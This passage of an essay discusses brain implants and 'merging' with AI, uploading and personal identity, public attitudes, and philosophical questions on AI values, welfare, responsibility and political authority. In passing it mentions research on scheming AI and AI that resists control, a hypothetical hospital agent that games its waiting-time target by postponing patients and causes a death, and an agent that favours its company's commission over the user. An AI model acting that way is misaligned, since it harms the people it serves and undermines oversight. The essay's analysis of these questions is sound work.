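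Altman has since co-founded a company, Merge Labs, to pursue the more literal kind of merging. OpenAI announced in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that it was helping to fund the company, whose long-term mission is "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". According to OpenAI, Altman is involved "in a personal capacity". Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* reported that the company started with $252 million. Merge Labs plans to connect with neurons using molecules instead of electrodes, according to Bowden's *Sam Altman's Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI* (2026).

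### What implants do in 2026

Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in an accident, became Neuralink's first patient in January 2024. *The Merge*, Vance's cover story for LIFE magazine, describes the operation. A surgeon removed a circle of Arbaugh's skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. When Arbaugh intends to move, the electrodes pick up the activity of nearby neurons, and software uses it to move a cursor. He can now browse the web and play chess without the stick he used to hold in his mouth.

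Neuralink had 21 trial participants in January 2026, up from 12 the previous September, according to Reuters. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* reports that seven of them had their operations at one London hospital. By November 2026 the total had passed 30. ElonX's *Neuralink statistics* shows that the company had done 19 implants by the end of 2025, half the 38 called for in a plan it once showed investors.

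Brain implants are being used for more varied tasks. In July 2026 Neuralink showed participants steering an electric wheelchair, according to 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026), a Chinese report on the company. Myle's *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* describes an implant the company is also testing, which turns imagined speech into audible words in the patient's former voice.

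In November the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial, which tests whether a device is safe and effective enough to sell. People with the nerve disease ALS may be eligible. Silverman points out in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the FDA has not approved the implant, and that the implant doesn't cure paralysis or restore movement, sensation or natural speech.

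China is further ahead in some respects. About 120 people there, spread across several research teams and companies, have had a working implant for more than a month, according to 脑机新声's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026), a Chinese trade report. In March 2026 regulators approved one of the devices for sale, which the report calls a world first for an invasive brain-computer interface. The device reads brain signals and inflates a glove that helps people with spinal injuries grip things. Doctors had written 12 prescriptions for it by November.

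Engineers measure the speed of these devices in bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question in which both answers are equally likely. Picking out one square on a grid of 1,024 takes ten such questions, so someone who clicks the right square once a second communicates at 10 bits per second. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* reports that three volunteers in a 2017 study at Stanford University reached between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that Neuralink's users have now passed 10, and that able-bodied people using a mouse usually reach 8 to 10.

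In *Think Fast*, the rival company Paradromics claims a far higher rate for its own device, over 200 bits per second. But the company measured this in sheep, by working out from their brain signals which sounds they were hearing. The test shows how much information the hardware can pick up, but not that a person could choose what to say at that speed.

Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a 2026 experiment in which two people tried to move their paralysed fingers while an AI model predicted which key each attempt was meant to press. One person typed 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute. The other typed 47 characters a minute, according to Smithsonian magazine's *An Experimental Brain Implant Allows People With Paralysis to Type Their Thoughts*. Either speed is a huge improvement for someone who can neither move nor speak,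 but a good typist is several times faster.

### Why a cursor is not extra intelligence

Vance writes that while other people use AI through chat windows, Arbaugh would have it "fused right into his brain". This misdescribes the implant, which does the job of a mouse. If Arbaugh asks a chatbot a question, he does so on his laptop and reads the answer on the screen, like everyone else. AI may help to interpret his brain signals, but it doesn't give him any knowledge or reasoning ability that he wouldn't have if he could use the laptop by hand.

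Adding intelligence would be much harder, for at least two reasons. First, engineers can decode movement because they know what the patient is trying to do. They ask him to move the cursor to a target, record what his neurons do, and train the software on thousands of such pairs. Nobody can supply the right answer for a half-formed idea about mathematics. Second, the device would have to write its results back into the brain in a form the brain could use. Some implants do send signals inward, such as those that restore hearing or calm the tremors of Parkinson's disease, but they deliver sound or simple electrical pulses rather than abstract knowledge.

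Today's implants also reach very little of the brain. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001 per cent of it, which is enough to control a cursor, whereas thoughts are spread all over the brain. Aleph is developing a rival method, but its estimate is, if anything, too high. If each electrode picked up ten neurons, 1,000 electrodes would record 10,000 of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons, or about one in nine million.

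Musk's case also assumes that the connection is what slows people down. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister dispute this in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025). They estimate that people's deliberate behaviour, from typing to solving a Rubik's cube, conveys only about 10 bits per second, although their senses gather around a billion. If this limit comes from the way people think, a brain implant will not remove it. The estimate covers only what people express through action, so an implant that read mental images directly might get more information, but it would not make the person think faster.

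### Would a faster link keep people in control?

Suppose someone supervises a team of AI agents and takes 30 seconds to check each decision, with 5 seconds spent reading and replying and 25 spent thinking. She can check two decisions a minute. A perfect implant that eliminated the reading and replying time would raise this to 2.4. If the agents make hundreds of decisions a minute, nearly all of them will still go unchecked.

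A supporter could reply that a real merger would speed up the 25 seconds too, because the machine would do part of the thinking. But then her control depends on whether that part shares her goals. If it does, engineers have already solved the alignment problem, and she could give the same AI instructions through an ordinary screen. If it doesn't, she has connected her brain to a system that works against her. This is also a problem for Altman's argument, since joining two parties does not give them the same goals. A merger might be a good way to benefit from aligned AI, but it can't replace alignment.

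Chess shows how a human can stop being useful in a partnership with a machine. For some years after Deep Blue's victory, a strong player working with a computer could beat a computer alone. Programs then improved so much that the human partner had little to add, even though the connection between the two worked fine.

Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *I love those who do not know how to live* argues that strict limits on AI would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion. Its author finds it hard to imagine people keeping their grasp on the world without an "accelerated fusion of man and machine". Even if this is right, it shows that a merger would be useful but gives no reason to expect one in time. AI agents already do a day's programming unaided, while the best-known implant is only now entering the trial that could lead to its sale.

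### Would the upload be you?

Uploading would avoid the brain's limits by replacing the brain, but no trial could show whether the person would survive. Suppose Maya has a disease that will destroy her brain in about ten years, and a clinic can offer her one of three treatments.

In the first case, surgeons replace 1 per cent of Maya's neurons each month with chips that respond exactly as the neurons did. After 100 months she has a fully electronic brain in her old body, and she has never noticed a change. In the second, a machine scans her brain overnight, destroying it, and in the morning a computer runs a perfect copy. In the third, the scan leaves her brain intact. The copy starts running, but Maya also wakes up in bed, still with her disease.

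Even if the chips and the copy are conscious, which many philosophers doubt, the main philosophical views of what survival requires lead to different conclusions about whether the person survives.

| | Gradual replacement | Copy, brain destroyed | Copy, brain left alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological view | Maya survives | She survives, if a copied mind counts | The copy is not her, and on some versions neither is the woman in bed |
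| Biological view | She survives while her body lives | She dies | She is the woman in bed |
| Parfit's view | As good as ordinary survival | About as good as ordinary survival | The copy gives her most of what matters in survival |

On the psychological view, which goes back to John Locke, Maya is whoever continues her mental life through overlapping chains of memories, intentions and character traits. Gradual replacement keeps these going in one place. In the second treatment, the copy has them too, but only because a machine transferred them. Some supporters of the view accept any reliable cause of this continuity, while others insist that the same brain must carry the memories forward.

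The third treatment is the most awkward for this view. The copy and the woman in bed both continue Maya's mental life, but one could be asleep while the other is awake, so they are two people and cannot both be Maya. Some philosophers therefore add that a person survives only if no one else also continues her mental life. Others say that she survives as whoever continues it most closely, presumably the woman in bed. Both answers have the strange consequence that, in the second treatment, whether Maya lives on in the computer would depend on whether a technician in another room destroyed her brain.

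The biological view, which the philosopher Eric Olson defends, avoids this. On this view, Maya is a living animal, and she goes wherever that animal goes. No scan can move an animal into a computer, so the copy is never her. With gradual replacement, she survives with a very elaborate artificial part, as long as her body stays alive. The difficulty is that if surgeons moved Maya's brain into another body, most people would say she had gone with it, although most of the animal had stayed behind.

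In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a machine that scans him on Earth and builds a replica on Mars. One day it leaves the original alive but with a damaged heart, and he talks to his replica knowing that he will die within days. Parfit concluded that dying while his replica lives on is about as good as ordinary survival, because what matters is that someone has the right psychological connection to him. He thought people were wrong to worry about whether that person is strictly him, which is an empty question once we know all the other facts.

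Maya is in the same position after the third treatment. On Parfit's view, she should find comfort in the copy, because it will finish her projects and love her children as she does. Many people feel that this misses the point, since she still has to lie in bed and die. Parfit thought this feeling came from a false belief in a deep further fact about who we are. His critics disagree with him mainly about whether that belief is false.

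Chalmers, who discusses uploading in the same 2010 paper as the intelligence explosion, shows how these cases can support opposite conclusions. If the copy isn't Maya when her brain survives, it is hard to see how destroying her brain could make it her, so the second treatment must kill her. But if she survives gradual replacement over 100 months, she should also survive it over 100 hours, or 100 seconds. A replacement that fast is hardly different from the second treatment, so that treatment must save her. These arguments can't both be right. The first fails if whether the copy is Maya depends on whether her original brain survives. The second may make the same mistake as the argument that a heap of sand can never be destroyed by removing one grain at a time. Chalmers is most confident about gradual replacement, and I would be too, because the reasons to doubt it also apply to the other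 treatments.

Susan Schneider, in *Artificial You* (2019), is more pessimistic. She discusses a novel in which a dying man has his mind scanned so that he can live on in an artificial body. He wakes on the operating table, still in his old body, and realises that someone else has gone off to live his life. Schneider argues that a mind is not a program, because a program is abstract, like an equation, while a mind is a particular thing with a place and a history. She is also wary of replacing the brain gradually, since nobody knows how much surgeons could replace before the person was gone. She advises staying humble about the metaphysics and avoiding drastic enhancements.

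This is good advice for a healthy person of thirty, who could lose fifty years of life. It is less persuasive for Maya in her last week. If she is going to die anyway, a procedure with even a small chance of saving her may be worth trying.

Most philosophers side with Schneider on uploading. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, which Chalmers ran with David Bourget, about 54 per cent of those who answered said or leaned towards saying that replacing a brain with a digital emulation is death. A little over a quarter chose survival. Respondents were more evenly divided about a teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter. About 40 per cent chose death and 35 per cent chose survival. Both procedures make a copy, so the difference probably reflects doubts about whether a computer can have a mind.

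### Notebooks and phones

Altman's remark about phones has a respectable precedent in philosophy. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and Chalmers argue that a person's mind can include objects outside the body. They compare two people who want to visit a museum in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers say that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed the museum was at that address before he looked it up. Not every reference book would meet their conditions. Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, trusts it automatically, and wrote the information there himself because he had accepted it as true.

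Critics such as Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reply that something can be connected to a mind without being part of it. Otto has to read his notebook, as he would a street sign. Even on Clark and Chalmers's view, a phone's address book qualifies as part of the mind more easily than a chatbot, whose answers the user has never seen before and ought to check.

If they are right, people began merging with their tools long before anyone put a chip in a brain, and the skull is not an important boundary. But this kind of merger promises much less than the Singularity story does. It doesn't help anyone survive death, since Otto's notebook would not be Otto after he died. It doesn't guarantee control either, because a company that can change what is on someone's phone could, on this view, change part of that person's mind.

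### What the public wants

Americans are much keener on brain implants as a treatment than as an upgrade. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement*, based on a survey from about 2021, found that 77 per cent favoured chips that would help paralysed people to move. Only 20 per cent would want a chip that helped them process information better, while 78 per cent would not. Fifty-six per cent thought widespread use of chips for this purpose would be bad for society, and 13 per cent thought it would be good.

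Their reasons were partly moral and partly practical. Some 63 per cent said the chips would meddle with nature and cross a line, and 60 per cent expected that most people would feel pressure to get one. Yet 53 per cent would find the chips more acceptable without surgery, which Subsense is trying to make unnecessary. The survey predates ChatGPT and Neuralink's first patient, so opinion may have changed.

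Later surveys elsewhere had similar results. Brstilo Lovrić, Singbo and Zujić (2026), in *Attitudes of Croatian Citizens Toward AI-Based Body Augmentation*, found that 71 per cent of 500 respondents rejected augmenting their bodies to control devices by thought, and 9 per cent were willing. In the United States, the Sentience Institute's survey on AI, morality and sentience (AIMS) found majority support for banning robot-human hybrids. Respondents may have pictured a film cyborg more than a patient like Arbaugh, so the result probably overstates opposition to real implants.

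Uploading got a warmer response in one small, unrepresentative study. In *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024) recruited 128 people online and showed them clips from a television series and a video game about uploaded characters. When asked, 38 per cent said they would upload if their body was dying. Only 28 per cent would accept surviving as a copy, so some people may be willing to upload only because they assume the upload would be the original. Most were concerned that the upload would not truly be them. The benefit they valued most was being there for loved ones after death, which a copy of Maya could arguably provide even if she herself had died.

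People's opinions about merging with machines may also be a poor guide to whether they use the technology. For *Evolving User Profiles and Adoption of Cyborg Technologies*, Frascaria, Festic and Latzer (2026) surveyed about 1,000 people in Switzerland in 2023 and another 1,078 in 2025 about non-medical devices that extend human abilities, including implants. The share who said they used one rose from 5.1 to 8.9 per cent. This is an upper limit, because some respondents counted pacemakers and other medical devices. Over the same period, average agreement with transhumanist ideas fell from 2.55 to 2.35 on a five-point scale.

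Frascaria and colleagues conclude that practical benefits now matter more than ideology. They also report that opinion is polarising, with the most enthusiastic group growing from 11.1 to 13.7 per cent and the sceptics from 40.8 to 42.6, but those changes are small enough to be due to chance. The fall in transhumanist belief is better supported, and it suggests that people could adopt this technology gradually, for convenience, without ever wanting to merge with machines.

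### Successors

In October 2026 Musk posted that spreading "super intelligence" to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and loads the main system, after which it is no longer needed. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects the reactions. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and took it to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Altman had used the same image in *The Merge* to describe the outcome to avoid. He wrote that if people failed to find a successful way to merge, they might be the bootloader for digital intelligence and then "fade into an evolutionary tree branch".

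Musk doesn't say in his post what should happen to people. Someone can hope that machines will explore the galaxy while people go on living on Earth, just as parents can take pride in their children's success without wanting to die. But the metaphor makes the darker reading natural, and it fits badly with Musk's original case for Neuralink, which was that people should keep up with machines.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who has long criticized transhumanism, thinks merging with machines is much the same as being replaced by them. In *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) argues that uploaded minds, which would have no bodies and could share memories at will, would be a new species. Torres also asks who would own the computers they ran on, and predicts that billionaires would never let the masses join them. The prediction is doubtful, since technology companies usually get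 rich by selling to the masses. The question about ownership is harder to dismiss, because an upload's existence would depend on whoever paid for the electricity.

In the October essay, Torres says that practically none of the world's 8.3 billion people want superintelligent AI or digital successors to take over, and that enthusiasts have not thought about how the transition would happen. Torres predicts that people might resist if they felt a tiny minority was replacing them, which is the war the title refers to, but advocates only debate and persuasion. The surveys on brain chips and hybrids support the claim that enthusiasts are a minority. However, more than a few respondents were interested, and the questions were about enhancement, not a takeover by AI or digital successors.

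Torres also applies the label "pro-extinctionist" to the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". The label is less convincing here, because in the passage Torres quotes, Alexander asks for time to solve the alignment problem and does not propose replacing anyone.

Whether a merger would count as extinction depends partly on what happened to Maya. If everyone on Earth freely chose the second treatment, the psychological view would imply that nobody had died, provided a copied mind counts as survival. On the biological view, everyone would have died, and humanity would be extinct even though no machine was hostile. Asking the uploads would not settle the question, because in either case they would all remember going to sleep and waking up, and would all say the procedure had worked.

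## Philosophical questions the two stories leave out

The Singularity story raises the question of whether a person survives being uploaded. Both stories mostly leave out other philosophical questions about AI that matter sooner, because they apply even to AI that causes neither extinction nor immortality. For example, a hospital that lets AI decide which patients get a bed has to tell it what to aim for, and someone has to be responsible for its mistakes.

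### What researchers publish

Extinction is a small part of published research on AI safety. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large databases for papers that combined a term for AI with a word such as "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers in the search, which closed on 1 November 2023, and added 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They then removed papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use, leaving 383.

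The largest group of these papers deals with noisy or unusual data, such as a blurred photograph that an image classifier gets wrong. Papers on existential risk belong to the smallest of the eight groups, "undesirable behavior", and make up only part of it. The review gives no percentage for them, but Kasirzadeh wrote in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025) that "a very small fraction" of the 383 papers dealt explicitly with extinction.

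That fraction depends heavily on the search. "Robust" is an everyday word in machine learning, so searching for it returned a lot of ordinary engineering papers. The review also left out online forums such as LessWrong, where people often discuss extinction.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) defines safety more narrowly, as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI. Silva used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by their titles and abstracts. It classed 2,182 as safety and 4,226 as ethics, defined as research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, but only 28 of the 2,182 (1.3 per cent) were mainly about scheming AI, controlling AI that might resist, testing for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks.

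Silva counts only those 28 papers as research on catastrophic risk, which is probably too strict. Another 761 papers are about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Some researchers do that work because they hope to catch a deceptive AI before it does damage, but that motive may not appear in a paper's title or abstract.

Serious researchers do study the subjects of the two stories. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers, this time including work from AI companies and institutes. The safety papers cover instrumental goals and AI that improves itself. Philosophers such as Chalmers and Thorstad study these subjects too. Research differs from the stories partly in how much attention it gives these subjects and partly in how precise its questions are. For example, a researcher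 is more likely to ask whether returns to AI research will stay above a threshold than whether the Singularity is coming.

Safety and ethics researchers seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers and found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. Both fields give some subjects little attention. *Brainrot* (2026) found only 10 papers on threats to thinking and mental health, such as addiction and the loss of skills, among 18,000 published at leading AI conferences in 2025. In Silva's collection, 313 ethics papers were mainly about philosophical foundations, and only one safety paper was about the welfare of AI. These figures cover little of philosophy as a whole, because philosophers mostly publish in journals and books.

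### Whose values, and who decides

In the extinction story, everyone wants to survive, so an AI is either on humanity's side or against it. In the Singularity story, a superintelligence gives people what they want, and their wishes seldom conflict. Neither story addresses how an AI should advise a dying man who wants to end his life when his wife thinks this is a sin and his doctor thinks it is his right.

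The philosopher Iason Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, divides the alignment problem into two parts. The technical part is how to get an AI to follow a set of values reliably, and the normative part is which values it should follow. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) shows that even an AI with only one user could follow several different things. For example, if Sam is trying to quit smoking but tells his AI assistant to order cigarettes, the assistant could follow his instruction or his goal of quitting.

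| What the AI follows | What it might do for Sam |
|---|---|
| His instructions | Order a lorryload, since he gave no number |
| His intentions | Order one packet of his usual brand |
| The preferences his behaviour reveals | Order a packet every Friday without asking, because he always buys one then |
| His ideal preferences | Order nicotine patches, if he would choose them when well informed and thinking clearly |
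| His interests | Order patches because they are better for him, even if he would never agree |
| Moral values | Also consider other people, such as the daughter who breathes his smoke |

Gabriel doubts that engineers can solve the technical part first and choose the values later. Reinforcement learning trains an AI to collect as much reward as possible over time, which resembles utilitarianism, the theory that people should produce as much happiness as possible. It may be harder to make such a system respect a right, because a right rules out certain actions however much reward they would bring. If the AI instead learns values by watching people, someone still has to decide whom it should watch, and people often behave badly.

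Even if a company discovered the true morality, it could not prove this to everyone, because reasonable people disagree about how to live. Building that morality into AI that everyone used would force it on those who rejected it. Gabriel therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles that people with different beliefs could accept. One option is human rights, which have supporters in many traditions, though people who oppose torture often disagree about whether the state owes everyone health care. Another option is to ask what rules people would choose if they did not know who they were or what they believed. He thinks they would want AI to be safe, would probably want people to be able to control it, and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from it and those who lose.

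His later work applies this to the AI industry's standards. Companies often aim to make AI helpful, honest and harmless. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel (2025) objects that this formula gives too little guidance and does not justify an AI's behaviour to the people it affects.

Relying on a fair process is hard because people also disagree about which processes are fair. A majority vote can override a minority's interests, while requiring everyone to agree lets one person block everything. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) adds that people with more power, expertise or information would have more influence over any real process. This is a good reason not to expect a fair process to settle everything, but a weaker reason to give up on fairness, since elections are worth having even though rich people have more influence over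 them.

A related dispute concerns the methods companies already use to give AI models values. They collect moral judgements from crowds, train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, or write a list of principles for the model to follow. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, argue that none of these methods justifies an AI in taking a side where reasonable people disagree. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, reply that the methods are ways of putting values into a machine, not of choosing them. Steingrüber and Baum are right, because either five employees or a citizens' assembly could write such a list of principles. But their reply doesn't answer the objection that, in practice, employees write it.

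For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had about 1,000 members of the public in 19 countries rank possible answers to sensitive questions. Their rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time with those of an AI model applying the company's written rules. The disagreements were mostly about politics, sexual content and conspiracy theories. OpenAI chose the questions, decided internally which changes to its rules to adopt, and did not check the final wording with the participants, all of whom could read English. It acknowledges that the process may not provide enough legitimacy. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI opposes AI whose control is "concentrated in the hands of a few", but for now the company has the last word on its own models' values.

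High average agreement can also hide a serious disagreement with a small group. Silva lists several papers showing that filters for toxic language, and methods that train models to avoid it, harm speakers of African American English. Even though almost everyone might agree that a chatbot should avoid abuse, a filter needs a standard for what counts as abuse, and that standard may come from people who don't speak the dialect.

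Some researchers would rather not start from public opinion. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes that AI aim for accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness instead of copying the values people happen to hold. Lawfulness is more controversial than accuracy, because a perfectly law-abiding AI would help a dictator enforce his laws. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that researchers who work on value alignment rarely define values.

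The company that runs an AI agent may also have commercial interests that conflict with the user's. Suppose someone asks the agent for the best hotel, and the company earns a commission from a particular hotel. The agent could be honest, harmless and very helpful while still working for the company rather than the user. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out that current alignment methods do not deal with this kind of conflict.

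### What people might owe an AI

Near the end of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the surviving astronaut disconnects HAL piece by piece while HAL tells him that it is afraid. The astronaut is acting in self-defence, but if HAL really can be afraid, he is also hurting someone, even if he is right to do it. The Singularity story also leaves out harm to machines. It promises people a life of leisure while machines do the work, and says little about whether the work is bad for the machines. Some fiction does take up the question, such as *R.U.R.*, in which a visitor comes to the factory hoping to free the robots.

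One question the two stories leave out is whether an AI could have moral status, meaning that what happens to it would matter for its own sake. Many philosophers think this requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Others think having goals and plans of one's own might be enough.

The best-known attempt to assess AI for consciousness is *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues. They assumed, as a working hypothesis, that the right kind of information processing would make a system conscious whatever it was made of. They then worked out what each of several leading scientific theories of consciousness would require of a machine, and drew up a list of 14 features. According to global workspace theory, for example, the brain has many specialised processes, and information becomes conscious when it enters a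 small central store that shares it with all of them. An AI with specialised parts, a central store of limited size and a way to broadcast the store's contents to those parts would have some of the 14 features. They concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but that there were no obvious technical barriers to building one with these features.

This is much better than asking a chatbot how it feels. A model trained on human writing will produce convincing sentences about fear or pain whether or not it feels anything, so its words are weak evidence either way.

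Long, Jeff Sebo and others went further in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), arguing that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon matter morally, and that companies should therefore start assessing their systems and preparing policies. People already reason this way about animals. A cook who thinks a crab might feel pain has a reason to kill it quickly, even though nobody can prove that it does.

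The neuroscientist Anil Seth disputes the working hypothesis behind the list of features. In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), he argues that consciousness may depend on being alive. A brain's activity is much harder to separate from its physical makeup than a program is from the computer it runs on. Neurons have to keep themselves alive as well as send signals, and Seth thinks experience may arise from the way the body regulates itself. If so, an AI could have all 14 features and feel nothing.

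Seth's objection is serious because nobody has shown that information processing is enough for experience. He does not claim to have ruled out conscious AI, though, and what metabolism adds to experience is also unproven. Someone who finds him fairly persuasive should lower their estimate of the chance that an AI matters morally. Whether the remaining chance justifies precautions depends on their drawbacks. For example, Anthropic has allowed some of its models to end persistently abusive conversations, which inconveniences users very little even if the models feel nothing.

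*AI alignment vs AI ethical treatment* argues that protecting people from AI and treating AI well may conflict. Safety researchers change models' goals, shut them down, and deceive them to see how they behave. Doing these things to a person would usually be seriously wrong. If an AI had similar moral status, some of the best ways to keep people safe might be wrong too. The simplest solution is not to build AI that merits moral consideration, but the paper argues that this is probably unrealistic. It would also require knowing which systems merit it.

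AI researchers disagree widely about when this might become a practical problem. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 of them in May 2024. The median respondent put the chance that some AI already had subjective experience at 1 per cent, rising to 25 per cent by 2034 and 70 per cent by 2100. Members of the American public gave broadly similar forecasts. The median researcher wanted to be 65 per cent confident that an AI had subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration. A 25 per cent chance in 2034 would fall short of that threshold, although a supporter of precautions would consider it very high.

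Only 17 per cent of the researchers agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience. Companies are also divided. Dreksler and colleagues report that Anthropic has begun to assess the welfare of its models, while Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, called such research "premature, and frankly dangerous". One danger is that people may become attached to a machine that feels nothing, or protect it with money that could have helped someone who can feel.

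### Who answers for the damage

Neither story helps much in deciding who is responsible when AI causes harm. In *The Terminator*, Skynet gets the blame, and nobody asks whether its manufacturer should pay compensation. The Singularity story can also excuse people, by suggesting that they aren't to blame for the results of progress they couldn't halt. In older versions of the extinction story, the makers are blamed for their pride, but that wouldn't help a court divide responsibility between a developer, a customer and a regulator.

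Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a bereaved customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. According to the Canadian tribunal that decided the case in 2024, the airline in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay the customer.

That case was easy, because the airline could have checked what its website told people. The philosopher Andreas Matthias considered harder cases in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that it is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour. A machine that learns as it works may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. It would then be unfair to hold either of them responsible, and the machine cannot take responsibility itself, so nobody is responsible.

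Suppose a hospital has an AI agent allocate beds and tells it to reduce waiting times. The agent learns to postpone patients likely to need long stays, because each takes up a bed that several others could use. One of the postponed patients dies. The developer never trained the agent to do this, the managers chose a sensible target, and the nurse who admits patients saw only a list of names.

Matthias's critics reply that using an unpredictable machine is a choice. A man who keeps a tiger cannot predict when it will attack, but he knows that it might, and this makes him more responsible for the result. The managers also knew that the agent would keep learning, and they could have checked each month whom it was postponing. The philosopher Deborah Johnson adds that the technology does not automatically create a responsibility gap, because people can decide in advance who will answer for what.

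This reply refutes the claim that nobody can be responsible, but it works better for compensation than for blame. A law can make the hospital pay even if its managers took every reasonable precaution. It would still be wrong to treat them as though they had decided to let the patient die. Some of the gap Matthias described therefore remains, although it is not unique to AI. When a large organisation does harm, dozens of employees may each have made a small, forgivable mistake.

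The patient's family may want more than money or someone to blame. Another critic, Daniel Tigard, points out that holding someone responsible can also mean demanding an explanation and a change in behaviour. The hospital can owe the family both, even if no individual deserves punishment. The question is therefore partly technical, because the hospital can't explain the decision unless someone can find out why the agent postponed that patient.

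Researchers were still working on the problem in 2025 and 2026. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list gaps in liability and accountability among the subjects that ethics papers discuss. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* quotes the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who want the law to look at "the people and companies that design, deploy, offer and use the technology". The European Union took a step in this direction in 2024, when it revised its product liability law to include software. People injured by a defective AI product can claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. They still have to show that the product was defective, which may be hard if it did what its makers intended but learned something unexpected.

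Agents that work for a day without supervision make the problem more pressing, because people check fewer of their steps. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch complains in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) that too many debates are about whether AI is a saviour or an existential threat, though it says it also takes long-term risks seriously. Concerns about accountability and long-term risk overlap, since a company that expects to pay for the damage its agents do has a reason to keep them under control.

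Consciousness could complicate the question of who is responsible for what an AI does. Most of the AI researchers whom Dreksler and colleagues surveyed agreed that an AI with subjective experience should be accountable for its actions. That seems reasonable if the AI understands what it is doing, but it would also make it easier for companies to shift blame onto the AI, and an AI that owns nothing cannot compensate the people it harms.

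### Handing over public decisions

An AI that seizes power by force, as in the extinction story, has no right to it. In the Singularity story, a superintelligence may govern so well that nobody minds. A harder case could arise much sooner. Suppose a parliament is considering whether to let an AI divide up the country's health budget, and the AI would do this better than politicians do. The AI is not hostile and the results would be good, but citizens might still have a legitimate complaint.

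The argument for handing over the decision is that power should go to whoever uses it best. If the AI's budget would save a thousand more lives a year, the people it would save have a strong claim to it. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that citizens have a right to competent government because governments force their decisions on everyone. He uses this to defend giving more political power to well-informed voters, but the argument applies equally to a well-informed machine.

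Some defenders of democracy answer that voters are more competent than they look. Steingrüber and Baum discuss a supporting theorem named after the Marquis de Condorcet. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with two possible answers, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. With more voters, the figure approaches 100. But if each has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 2 per cent of the time. Real voters also influence one another, so their judgements are not independent.

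This is a risky way to defend democracy against AI. If accuracy justifies the majority's power, a machine that is right 99 per cent of the time has a better claim to it than those 101 voters. The theorem also applies only if a question has a correct answer. There may be one for which vaccine works best, but perhaps not for how to divide spending between the old and the young.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund objects to rule by experts even when they are right. He imagines telling one, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Your doctor may know exactly what you should eat, but this doesn't entitle her to lock your fridge. Similarly, an AI could be correct about the health budget without being entitled to impose it.

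However, governments already force people to follow expert advice, for example on food safety. This is legitimate because elected politicians gave the experts their powers and can take them back. In many countries, politicians set an inflation target, an independent central bank chooses the interest rate, and parliament can change the law if it dislikes the results. An AI could have authority on similar terms.

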